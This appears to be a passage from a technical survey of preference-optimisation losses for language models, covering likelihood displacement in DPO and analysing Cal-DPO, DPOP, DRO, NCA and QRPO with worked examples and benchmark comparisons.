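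### Why preferred responses lose probability

As the loss falls during training, the average log-probability of the preferred responses often falls too. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. NVIDIA saw it in its DPO runs for Nemotron-4, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows it in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic-HH. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also reports the fall on test data.

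One explanation is the shape of the loss. Fisch and colleagues' proof implies that DPO can minimise its loss by lowering the probabilities of rejected responses alone. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) add in *Rethinking DPO* that this is easier than raising the probabilities of preferred responses. If the preferred response has a reference probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, raising the preferred response's probability to 1 would increase its log-ratio by only 0.92, while cutting the rejected one's to 0.001 would lower its log-ratio by 4.6.

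The loss permits the fall, but this doesn't explain why training produces it. DPO's gradient pushes the two log-probabilities in opposite directions with equal strength. If a model could adjust the score of every response separately, each step on a pair would raise the probability of the preferred response.

Real models can't do that, because their responses share parameters. Razin and colleagues study the simplest case, with one prompt and single-token responses. The model turns the prompt into a hidden vector, has another vector for each token, and scores a token by taking the dot product of the two. DPO shifts the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each vector is a single number on a scale from no to yes, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at 2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" shifts the prompt's vector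 by +1, which lowers the score of "Never" by 3 and of "No" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown, as the loss requires, but the probability has moved to "Yes".

Something very similar happened when Razin and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, on that preference. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

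For longer responses, they derived a score of how similar the model's internal representations of two responses are. The score is the dot product of the two responses' summed hidden vectors, minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on separate groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, chosen at five levels of this score. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues had described the problem earlier in *Smaug* (2024) and attributed it to pairs that differ by only a few edits. Edit distance did not predict the fall in this test, although Fisch and colleagues' four-word example shows that near-identical responses can cause it.

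Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, identify another weakness in the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss can also be derived from a problem that penalises only the responses in the dataset. Each of these responses contributes π_ref · t log t to the penalty, where t is the ratio of its new probability to its old one. That expression is lowest at t = 0.37, not at t = 1, where the probability is unchanged. A policy can therefore reduce its penalty by cutting the responses in the dataset to about a third of their old probability and moving the rest to text that carries no penalty. The optimal policies for this problem cut them at least that far whenever some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high. Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with ½(log t)², which is lowest at t = 1, and report results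 competitive with DPO's. Their proof shows that the DPO loss cannot rule out such policies, but it does not show that training finds them.

### When the fall does harm

Sometimes the preferred response should become less likely. In the earlier toy case with responses A, B and C, A is preferred to C, but the optimal policy makes both less likely because B is better than either.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) also summarises an arithmetical reason to expect some decline. Averaged over the reference policy's own responses, log(π_θ/π_ref) equals −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), which is never positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses, so those responses resemble its usual output, and their average log-ratio should drop as soon as the policy changes. A finite set of responses can still gain probability at the expense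 of all the others, so the drop is not inevitable.

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if probability moves from the preferred response to equally good ones, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. They suspect it is often benign in general instruction-following, where many answers are acceptable and DPO works well.

Their main experiment shows the catastrophic kind. They tried to make two models refuse unsafe requests more often by training them on pairs of their own responses, with refusals preferred. The models already refused most such requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the smaller Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. As with "No" and "Never", training on a preference between two refusals shifted probability towards compliance. Training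 on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity, after adjusting for length, raised the refusal rate instead.

Mathematics is another risky case. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that only a few responses to a problem are correct, so if a correct solution loses probability, most of it will go to wrong ones.

### The three terms of the loss

Write u for the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) of the preferred response and v for that of the rejected one. The Cal-DPO loss is

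L_Cal-DPO = −log σ(u − v) + (u − 1/(2β))² + (v + 1/(2β))².

The first term is the DPO loss without its β. The second pulls the preferred response's log-ratio towards 1/(2β), where its implicit reward is ½. The third pulls the rejected response's implicit reward towards −½.

These targets come from a more general form, which sets the target for each log-ratio to r(x, y)/β. With measured rewards on a suitable scale, that form would keep the order, the gap, the level and the scale across prompts. Ordinary preference data contain no rewards, so Xiao and colleagues assign ½ to every winner and −½ to every loser. UltraFeedback includes GPT-4's ratings, but the version they used reduces each set of rated responses to one winner and one loser.

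On such data, Cal-DPO sets a level without using any measured magnitude. For the three responses with rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9, the sum of the squared terms over all three pairs is lowest at implicit rewards of −½, 0 and ½. DPO with hard labels also spaces the rewards evenly, but Cal-DPO fixes the size of the spacing. The level can also be wrong. If two responses score 0.7 and 0.5 where the reference policy averages 2.0, Cal-DPO makes the first more likely, although it is much worse than what the model would normally write.

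Rearranging the two squared terms shows what they add to earlier losses. Together they equal

½(u − v − 1/β)² + ½(u + v)².

The first part has the same form as IPO's loss, but its target for the gap is twice as large. The second part is new and penalises any movement of the two log-ratios in the same direction. In the opening example, it is 0 when the log-ratios are 10 and −10, and 800 when they are −10 and −30.

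The DPO term in Cal-DPO has little effect compared with the squared terms. At the start of training, its gradient with respect to each log-ratio has magnitude 0.5, while that of the squared terms has magnitude 1/β, which is 10 at β = 0.1 and 1,000 at β = 0.001. Cal-DPO is therefore closer to IPO with a fixed reward level than to DPO.

### Calibration and the partition function

Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated if the log-ratio equals r(x, y)/β for the responses in the data. If this held for every possible response to a prompt, each response would have probability π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). These terms sum to the partition function Z(x), and probabilities must sum to one, so full calibration is possible only if Z(x) = 1.

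In the toy case with A, B and C, the calibrated "probabilities" would add up to 3.78, so no policy can match them. Minimising the squared errors, averaged over the reference policy's responses, gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.43 and 0.11 instead of the optimal policy's 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05, so B drops from first place to second. Subtracting β log Z(x) from every reward for the prompt would make the targets add up to 1, but Cal-DPO does not calculate Z(x).

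Training on a finite set of pairs can still work, because the two responses in a pair make up a tiny share of the model's total probability. A response of 100 tokens with an average token probability of 0.5 has a probability of about 10^−30. At β = 0.1 its target log-ratio is 5, so training should make it 148 times as likely, which takes very little probability from other responses.

No probability can exceed 1, so this response's log-ratio can never exceed 69. A target of 50, at β = 0.01, is possible in principle, but at β = 0.001 the target is 500, which training cannot reach. Xiao and colleagues searched values of β from 0.001 to 0.1 and found that small ones usually did better, while large ones kept the policy too close to the reference. They give 0.001 as the value in their experiments. At that setting the squared terms steadily push preferred responses up and rejected ones down, and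 the policy never becomes calibrated in the defined sense. Their optimiser, RMSprop, scales updates by the recent size of the gradients, which probably explains why training still worked despite such large errors.

### The two theorems

Both theorems concern an idealised loss that averages over all the reference policy's responses and uses their true rewards. Theorem 1 states that the idealised first term has the same minimum as KL(π_opt ‖ π_θ), the divergence that a model minimises when it imitates good responses in proportion to exp(r/β). It also states that the gradient contains a negative part, which lowers the probability of responses that the policy makes too likely for their reward. Over the full set of responses, this negative part adds up to zero, because raising some probabilities always lowers others. It has an effect only when the loss uses a few sampled responses instead of the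 full set, as with preference pairs.

Theorem 2 states that the idealised loss is an upper bound on KL(π_θ ‖ π_opt), the divergence that RLHF minimises. Xiao and colleagues conclude that DPO, RLHF and Cal-DPO all lead to the same best policy, given enough data and a sufficiently flexible model.

The bound is false as stated. Suppose two responses both have a reward of zero, and the reference policy gives the first a probability of one in a million. Since the rewards are equal, the reference policy is optimal. A trained policy that gives each response a probability of one half has a divergence of 6.2 from the optimum, but an idealised Cal-DPO loss of only 1.2. The proof wrongly replaces a plain sum over responses with an average under the reference policy, which gives almost no weight to responses that the reference policy rarely writes. Those responses are the ones that gain probability in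 the worst cases of displacement, so the theorem provides no guarantee where one would be most useful, and the case for Cal-DPO depends on its experiments.

### Results against DPO

Xiao and colleagues ran their largest comparison on UltraFeedback, starting from Zephyr-7b-sft, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. In the table, "best other method" is the highest score among SLiC, IPO, f-DPO (DPO with other divergences in place of KL) and CPO (which adds a likelihood term for the preferred response).

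| Benchmark (%) | Starting model | DPO | Best other method | Cal-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 3.21 | 10.49 | 13.32 (CPO) | 21.72 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 28.13 | 21.76 | 33.74 (SLiC) | 34.87 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 2.04 | 1.36 | 2.15 (CPO) | 2.42 |
| ARC (school science) | 58.28 | 61.26 | 62.01 (f-DPO) | 63.23 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 41.09 | 43.27 | 42.39 (f-DPO) | 43.55 |
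| GPQA (graduate science) | 29.36 | 28.44 | 28.45 (CPO) | 29.78 |
| MMLU-PRO (professional knowledge) | 27.64 | 26.73 | 27.04 (CPO) | 28.38 |

DPO made the model worse at both kinds of maths and Cal-DPO made it better, which is consistent with displacement having taken probability away from correct solutions. Cal-DPO's implicit rewards for preferred responses also rose during training and stayed positive. But SLiC comes within about one point of Cal-DPO on GSM8K without a term that sets the level of the reward. Its loss stops widening the gap between preferred and rejected responses once the gap reaches a fixed margin, so much of the improvement on GSM8K may come from limiting the gap. This is a weaker explanation for the IFEval result, where Cal-DPO beats every other method by at least 8 points. The MATH scores are all too close to zero to mean much.

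Xiao and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on human preferences and used GPT-4 as the judge. The table shows win rates against the fine-tuned starting model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | TL;DR, against starting model | TL;DR, against preferred | HH, against starting model | HH, against preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 57.6% | 69.3% | 59.4% |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 69.4% | 55.3% | 65.3% | 55.3% |
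| DPOP | 73.0% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 57.9% |
| CPO | 73.1% | 58.9% | 72.3% | 63.4% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6% | 59.4% | 73.5% | 64.6% |

Cal-DPO leads in every comparison, but it beats CPO by between 0.5 and 2.5 points, and Xiao and colleagues give no error margins. Some of the published examples also raise doubts about the DPO baseline. In one, the DPO model answers a question about a prom date by repeating variations of "I'm not a good match for you" until it reaches the length limit. Displacement or poor tuning could cause such loops, although Xiao and colleagues state that they tuned the baselines thoroughly.

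The third experiment used GPT-2 Large to complete IMDb film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Cal-DPO reached an average reward of 0.645, against 0.617 for DPO, 0.626 for PPO and 0.632 for DPOP. Its text also had the lowest perplexity (32.3, against 34.2 for DPO), meaning that a standard GPT-2 model assigned it the highest average probability per token. Xiao and colleagues do not report how far each policy moved from the reference, so Cal-DPO may have gained some of its reward by moving further.

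On AlpacaEval 2, Cal-DPO had higher raw and length-controlled win rates than DPO. Xiao and colleagues also added the two squared terms to IPO and SLiC, and report that Cal-IPO and Cal-SLiC beat the originals on Anthropic-HH. The comparison of IPO with Cal-IPO comes closest to isolating the effect of the level, but the added terms also change the gap. The IPO loss alone is lowest at an implicit reward gap of 0.5, the squared terms at 1, and their sum at 0.67. A cleaner test would add only ½(u + v)² to IPO, which keeps the target gap at 0.5.

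### Likelihood terms and DPOP

The simplest way to protect preferred responses is to keep imitating them. DPO with a likelihood term minimises

L_DPO − α log π_θ(y_w|x),

where α sets the strength of the imitation. Cho and colleagues object that a suitable α is hard to find. With β = 0.1 and α = 1, both common settings, the likelihood term at first pushes the preferred response up 20 times as strongly as the DPO term does, and unlike the DPO term it never fades. When they trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters for 100 passes over a small part of UltraFeedback, this loss drove preferred responses towards certainty and took the policy far from the reference.

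DPOP (DPO-Positive), which Pal and colleagues proposed, intervenes only when the preferred response has fallen below its reference probability. With r_w and r_l now standing for the implicit rewards of the two responses, its loss is

−log σ(r_w − r_l − λ · max(0, −r_w)).

The penalty increases the loss when the preferred response's implicit reward falls, but a larger fall in the rejected response's implicit reward can offset this. If λ is 1, for example, a fall of 2 in the rejected response's reward offsets a fall of 1 in the preferred response's. Cho and colleagues therefore argue that DPOP shares DPO's basic fault, although in their training run it raised the preferred responses' probabilities and kept the model close to the reference. Their method, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with an equal mixture of its current and reference probabilities. This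 mixture can't fall below half the reference probability, so lowering the rejected response's probability can reduce the loss only a little.

| Model and benchmark (%) | DPO | DPO with a likelihood term | DPOP | Bounded DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IFEval | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.5 | 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | 72.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 27.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 | 30.0 |

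Each figure comes from a single run, and the differences are small next to the 11 points that Cal-DPO gained over DPO on IFEval with a different model. Two other experiments suggest that likelihood terms help a little. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, adding a likelihood term prevented the collapse, though filtering the data raised refusals further. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) added a weak likelihood term to DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, while the raw win rate stayed at 21.9%.

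Training can seriously harm a model's performance on other tasks even when it keeps the preferred responses at a stable level. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on preferences about financial filings, using a likelihood term and a version of DPO that averages log-probabilities over tokens. The preferred responses stayed almost exactly at their reference level, and over 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected responses came from pushing down the rejected ones. Across eight runs, accuracy at extracting facts from filings barely changed, but accuracy at sorting queries into five categories, a task absent from the preference data, fell by 30 points. Yuan did not run a version without the likelihood term, so the damage might have been worse without it.

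### An independent test

There seems to be only one independent test of Cal-DPO. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, five times each, on pairs of the model's own answers to GSM8K problems. Cal-DPO solved 52.2% of the test problems and DPO 49.8% (p = 0.09), but Li required a p-value below 0.0026 to allow for 19 comparisons. A variant that Li labels DPOP reached 53.6% (p = 0.02), which also misses that threshold. Accuracy varied by about two points between runs of the same method, so the test could easily have missed a real gain of that size. Still, the result suggests that Cal-DPO's 13-point lead over DPO on GSM8K with Zephyr was due in good part to that model, its data or its DPO baseline.

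Li used default settings and lists Cal-DPO among the methods with pathological training because its loss ended between 10 and 45. This may misinterpret the loss, since the two squared terms alone start at 50 when β = 0.1, Li's general setting. A final loss in that range would then mean that the policy had moved only part of the way to its targets. Cal-DPO might do better with tuning, but IPO, which sets a target for the gap but not the level, scored 52.4% in the same test.

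## Regression on the reward of a single response

Pairwise losses treat a pair of good responses like a pair of bad ones. On the earlier prompt where the reference policy's responses average a reward of 2.0, DPO and Cal-DPO initially lower the probability of the 2.8 response when it is paired with the 3.0 response, and raise the probability of the 0.7 response when it is paired with the 0.5 response. A gap-matching loss changes these probabilities in the same directions, but less strongly.

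*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) argues that such pairs give the policy conflicting updates, and its method trains on one response at a time instead. The conflict is worst when the data contain only one pair per prompt. If a squared gap-matching loss compared all four responses with one another, the probability of the 2.8 response would rise, because the comparisons with the two much lower-reward responses would raise it more than the comparison with the 3.0 response would lower it.

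### The missing threshold

The formula for the best policy gives each response its own target:

β log(π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

A response should become more likely if its reward is above the threshold β log Z(x) and less likely if its reward is below it. The threshold lies between the average reward of the reference policy's responses and the highest reward, and it moves towards the highest reward as β shrinks. In the toy case with responses A, B and C, the average reward is 1.1. The threshold is 1.33 at β = 1 and 1.50 at β = 0.5, so only B, with a reward of 2, should gain probability.

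Pairwise losses avoid the threshold because it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. With a single response it doesn't cancel, so a developer has to find log Z(x) some other way.

### Learning the threshold with a second network

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, train a second network to predict the threshold. They wanted to use feedback on single responses, such as a user's thumbs-up, which is much more plentiful than comparisons. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), minimises

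½ ( r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) )²

over the policy and the second network, V. They prove that if the training responses cover everything the reference policy could write, this loss has a single minimum, where the policy is optimal and V(x) equals β log Z(x).

Real data are far from meeting that condition. For a fixed policy, the best V(x) is the average of reward minus implicit reward over the responses to that prompt. If each prompt has one response and V is flexible enough, V can memorise the rewards, which brings the loss to zero without changing the policy. If a prompt has several responses, substituting the best V(x) turns the loss into the squared gap-matching loss over all pairs of those responses. DRO therefore learns the reward level only to the extent that V generalises from other prompts.

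Richemond and colleagues tested DRO on UltraFeedback's ratings with T5 models of 770 million and 3 billion parameters. In a short run with the smaller model, a version with separate networks for the policy and V won 76.6% of comparisons with the starting model. Using one network for both cut this to 55.5%, while using a single value of V for a whole batch cut it to 72.1%. In the main runs, DRO beat Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single responses labelled good or bad, by 63.4% to 36.6% with the smaller model and 57.5% to 42.5% with the larger. KTO received only a label showing whether each rating was above the batch average, so DRO's lead may come from the extra information in the ratings.

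DRO also gives each response a single reward. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) objects that this makes poor use of rewards for individual reasoning steps.

*Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2025) removes the second network and calculates Z(x) from the dataset. It reports better results than DRO or KTO, but its formula changes the problem. The formula sums π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β) over only the few responses the dataset contains for each prompt. The target probabilities of those responses therefore sum to 1, which leaves no probability for any other text. If a prompt has only one response, that response's target probability is 1, however low its reward. This is closer to imitating the dataset than to solving the RLHF problem.

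### Noise contrastive alignment

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, estimate Z(x) from K scored responses to the same prompt. Their method, noise contrastive alignment (NCA), trains the model to tell whether a response came from the optimal policy or from the reference policy. Let h be a response's implicit reward, and let w be its exp(r/α) divided by the total for all K responses, where α is a constant that scales the rewards. The loss for the response is

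−w log σ(h) − (1/K) log σ(−h).

The first term raises h and the second lowers it. They balance at h = log(K · w), so a response gains probability if its share w is above 1/K. For rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9 with α = 1, the implicit rewards settle at −0.58, 0.17 and 0.22. The highest is still 0.8 above the lowest and 0.05 above the middle one, and the loss now also fixes the absolute value of each implicit reward.

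This level is relative to the K responses in the data. The best of them always has a share of at least 1/K, so NCA never lowers its probability, even if the model would normally write something much better. This can easily happen with UltraFeedback, whose responses come from various other models. NCA would still raise the probability of the 0.7 response in the pair of bad ones.

NCA stops preferred responses from losing probability. Chen and colleagues trained a Mixtral model on pairs of solutions to reasoning problems, where the preferred solution is often the correct one. The likelihood of preferred responses rose during NCA training and fell during DPO training. The average score on eight reasoning, coding and maths benchmarks rose from 56.3 to 57.9 with NCA and fell to 50.1 with DPO. These pairs had no reward values, so NCA's advantage cannot come from better use of reward magnitudes.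 With such pairs, NCA gives every preferred response the same target of log 2, or 0.69, and lowers the probability of rejected responses without limit.

### An exact partition function

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) avoids both the second network and the estimate of Z(x). Matrenok and colleagues begin by grouping responses with the same reward. In the sum for Z(x), every response in a group has the same factor exp(r/β), so

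Z(x) = the average of exp(r/β) over the rewards of the reference policy's responses.

Z(x) therefore depends only on how the rewards are distributed, and the text of the responses does not matter.

Sampling some responses and averaging exp(r/β) is still hopeless at the usual values of β. Suppose the rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With n samples, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of Z(x), is

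√( (exp(1/β²) − 1) / n ).

At β = 0.1, reducing the error to the size of Z(x) itself takes e^100 samples, or about 10^43 (Matrenok and colleagues give about 10^40). The number is so large because the average of exp(10r) comes mostly from rewards about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and only about one response in 10^23 scores that high. It also depends heavily on the scale of the rewards. With a standard deviation of 0.366, as in the three-response example, about 660,000 samples would be enough, which is still far too many to draw for every prompt.

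A developer who knew the exact distribution of the rewards could calculate the average from a formula, without sampling. But reward models produce a different distribution for every prompt, so QRPO replaces the reward with one whose distribution is always the same. The quantile reward q(x, y) is the share of the reference policy's responses to x that score no higher than y. A response that matches or beats 90% of them has a quantile reward of 0.9.

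One tenth of the reference policy's responses have quantile rewards between 0 and 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, whatever their original scores. The quantile rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the average becomes a simple integral:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This value is exact and is the same for every prompt. The QRPO loss is the squared error between a response's implicit reward and its target:

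L_QRPO = ( q(x, y) − β log Z − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) )².

Before training, the reference policy generates n responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them along with the training responses. The estimated quantile reward of a training response is the share of the n scores that are no higher than its own. Training then minimises the loss by ordinary gradient descent. The training responses can come from people, another model or the reference policy, so developers can reuse the n responses as training data.

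The even spread requires rewards with many possible values. Right-or-wrong rewards produce too many ties, so Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for such cases, based on how often each value occurs. They leave testing it to future work.

### Which responses gain probability

At β = 0.1, Z is about 2,203 and the threshold β log Z is 0.77, so only responses in the top 23% by reward should become more likely. At β = 0.01, the threshold is 0.954, so only the top 4.6% should. The table shows the factor by which the optimal policy multiplies a response's probability.

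| Quantile reward | Factor at β = 0.1 | Factor at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 37 |
| 0.90 | 3.7 | 0.0045 |
| 0.77 | 1.0 | 10^−8 |
| 0.50 | 0.067 | 2 × 10^−20 |

At β = 0.1, the top 23% of responses receive 90% of the probability, and a middling response becomes 15 times less likely. In one of the preference datasets that Matrenok and colleagues used, the preferred responses had an average quantile reward of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. At β = 0.1, training raised the average log-probability of the preferred responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. At values of β from 0.0001 to 0.01, both fell, as one would expect when the quantile reward above which a response becomes more likely is 0.954 or higher.

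Matrenok and colleagues argue that fixed targets prevent probability from drifting to unintended text, as it can with pairwise losses. The argument is convincing only when β is large enough for a fair number of training responses to clear the threshold. They obtained their best chat results at β = 0.0003, where only about one reference response in 400 clears it. At that setting, a middling response has a target log-ratio of about −1,660, which training cannot reach. Nearly every update lowers the probability of a training response, and the policy improves only if the freed probability happens to move to better text. They acknowledge this problem and report that models trained with small β improved quickly at first and later deteriorated sharply. They consider such settings unsuitable for training general-purpose models.

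They recommend a larger β and several rounds, each using the latest policy as its reference. As with REBEL, N rounds at β would match one round at β/N if the rewards stayed the same. But the rewards change if developers recalculate the quantiles against each new reference policy. With recalculated quantiles and β = 0.1, a response at the top becomes 10 times as likely in each round, so two rounds make it 100 times as likely. A single round at β = 0.05 would make it only 20 times as likely.

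### The link to best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling is a simple way to get better responses without training. The model writes N responses, and the user sees the one with the highest reward. This multiplies the probability of a response whose reward is at quantile q by N · q^(N−1).

QRPO's optimal policy exactly matches best-of-N sampling if the reward is log q instead of q. Z is then β/(β + 1), and the optimal policy multiplies each response's probability by (1/β + 1) · q^(1/β), which corresponds to N = 1/β + 1. Matrenok and colleagues take this result from earlier work on training models to imitate best-of-N sampling.

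With q itself as the reward, the optimal QRPO policy closely but not exactly matches best-of-N sampling from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, N is 11. The best of 11 responses has an average quantile reward of 0.92, and the optimal policy's responses average 0.90. A perfectly trained model would thus need to generate only one response to do about as well as the best of 11 from the reference policy. At β = 0.0003, that response would have to match the best of more than 3,000.

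### What quantiles discard

Quantile rewards keep the order of the rewards and the level of each response, but discard the original gaps. If the responses with rewards of 0.1, 0.85 and 0.9 are also the reference sample, their quantile rewards are 0.33, 0.67 and 1. This even spacing is the same error that DPO makes with hard labels. A larger reference sample would change the spacing, because the difference between two quantile rewards is the share of reference responses that score between them. If few responses score between 0.85 and 0.9, the quantile rewards for those two scores would be close together.

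A quantile gap therefore measures how rare an improvement is, not how large it is. Suppose the worst 5% of responses to one prompt contain a dangerous medical error, and the worst 5% to another are merely clumsy. QRPO gives both groups the same targets. VCB also removes the scale across prompts, but unlike QRPO it keeps the relative sizes of the gaps within a prompt. QRPO's advantage is that its targets don't depend on the reward model's units, and a given β has the same effect on every prompt.

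Developers can apply a further function f to the quantile reward. Z is then the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1, which they need to compute only once for each β. For example, if f converts quantiles into the corresponding values of a standard normal distribution, Z = exp(1/(2β²)). This spreads out the best and worst responses and bunches the middling ones, as many reward models do. But it imposes the same bell curve on every prompt, so a prompt whose responses differ trivially gets the same spread of rewards as one whose responses differ seriously. Matrenok and colleagues also give the formula for a normal distribution with any mean and standard deviation. Estimating these for each prompt would restore the scale across prompts if the original rewards were roughly normal.

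The normal curve causes practical problems. Its threshold is 1/(2β) standard deviations above the mean. At β = 0.1 that is 5 standard deviations, and only about one response in 3.5 million scores that high. Moving the threshold back to the 77th percentile would require a β of about 0.7. A response that beats the whole reference sample would also have an infinite reward unless the developer capped it.

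With small β, the choice of function may hardly matter. Matrenok and colleagues prove that a broad class of smooth, increasing functions leads to nearly the same optimal policy, once β is adjusted for each function's slope at the top. The best responses end up with almost all the probability, so the gaps among the rest have little effect. log q falls outside this class only because it is infinite at zero, and it performed slightly worse than q in preliminary experiments.

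A different transformation would keep more of the original reward gaps. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) also sets a threshold for each prompt from sampled responses, though it is not a successor to QRPO.

Its method passes the difference between the reward and the threshold through a sigmoid. This preserves the relative gaps between rewards near the threshold and compresses only the gaps between extreme rewards.

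### How many reference responses are enough

With n reference responses, the standard error of an estimated quantile reward is √(q(1 − q)/n). For a response at the 77th percentile with n = 10, this is 0.13. An error of that size shifts the target log-ratio by 1.3 at β = 0.1 and by 13 at β = 0.01, so a smaller β requires more reference responses.

The problem is clearest for a response that beats all ten reference responses, which gets an estimated quantile reward of 1. If it also came from the reference policy, the chance that its true quantile reward is below the threshold is about 6% at β = 0.1 but 60% at β = 0.01. At β = 0.01, therefore, most of the responses that QRPO makes more likely should become less likely.

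Matrenok and colleagues varied the number of reference responses, n, while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from Magpie-Air, a dataset with responses from a stronger Llama model. The reward rose steadily with n when they trained on the model's own responses, but one to three reference responses were nearly enough when they trained on the dataset's responses. They explain that the stronger model's responses mostly score above the reference policy's, so extra reference responses add little precision.

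The better source of training data depended on β. At β = 0.1, training on the model's own responses led to higher rewards, even with fairly few reference responses. At β = 0.003, training on the dataset's responses led to the highest rewards of all, and training on the model's own came close only with many reference responses.

The main comparisons, in which QRPO was usually among the best methods, used one reference response per prompt on Magpie-Air, three on UltraFeedback and 20 on coding problems. With a single random reference response, the estimated quantile reward is 1 if the training response scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. These labels are correct on average, since a response at the 90th percentile gets a 1 nine times out of ten, and a model can learn the average from many similar prompts. But each label contains no more detail than a single preference verdict, so QRPO's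 results on Magpie-Air are little evidence that finer reward information helps.

### Use in Apertus

QRPO's most prominent use so far is in Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss universities and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. *Apertus* (2025) describes training the first models with a length-normalised version of QRPO and ten reference responses per prompt. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) used DPO for the second generation, as reported in *Apertus 1.5*, and they do not explain the change in their account of the alignment stage. No direct successor to QRPO seems to have appeared in 2026.

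Their version of DPO largely avoids pairs in which both responses are good or both are bad. During online training, the current policy writes 12 responses to each prompt for the 8-billion-parameter model and eight for the 70-billion-parameter model. A judge model scores them, and DPO trains on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. The highest of 12 is almost certainly better than the policy's usual response, and the lowest almost certainly worse, so the ranking also indicates whether each response is above or below the policy's usual level. This method requires new responses throughout training, whereas QRPO can use reference responses collected once, in advance. The 70-billion-parameter model also needed a round of offline DPO first, because online DPO alone made its responses short and brittle.

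## Errors in reward values and losses that allow for them

Methods that keep reward magnitudes need those magnitudes to be accurate. Most take them from a reward model, which learns from comparisons and can rank responses well while misjudging the size of the gaps between them. Zhao advises developers to judge a reward model by its accuracy on new pairs, the reliability of its predicted probabilities and the behaviour of the models it trains, and not to treat its raw scores as absolute utilities. With hard labels, an error in the size of a gap doesn't affect DPO as long as the right response still scores higher. A gap-matching loss passes the error on to the policy, which may be why VCB had a larger lead on the dataset where its reward model was more accurate.

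An error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels out, and β can absorb an error in the overall scale. Uneven errors are harmful because the reward model enlarges some reward gaps more than others.

### What sets the size of the scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives reward gaps a fixed meaning in theory, but in practice the size of the scores also depends on how closely the reward model fits its training data. Doubling all the scores cuts the Bradley-Terry loss on a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 1 from 0.31 to 0.13, and raises the loss on a wrongly ordered one from 1.31 to 2.13. The scores therefore grow until further growth would add as much loss on wrongly ordered pairs as it removes on correctly ordered ones.

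Suppose, for simplicity, that a reward model gives every pair the same gap. If it orders 73% of the training pairs correctly, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.0. If it memorises more of the data and orders 95% correctly, the best gap rises to 2.9, although the responses are no better or worse. If it orders every pair correctly, the best gap is infinite. Memorisation probably also stretches the gaps unevenly, making them larger for familiar kinds of response.

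Some reward models don't use this scale. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tests the predicted probabilities of Bradley-Terry reward models and leaves out two models trained with quantile regression because their scores cannot be read as utilities in this sense.

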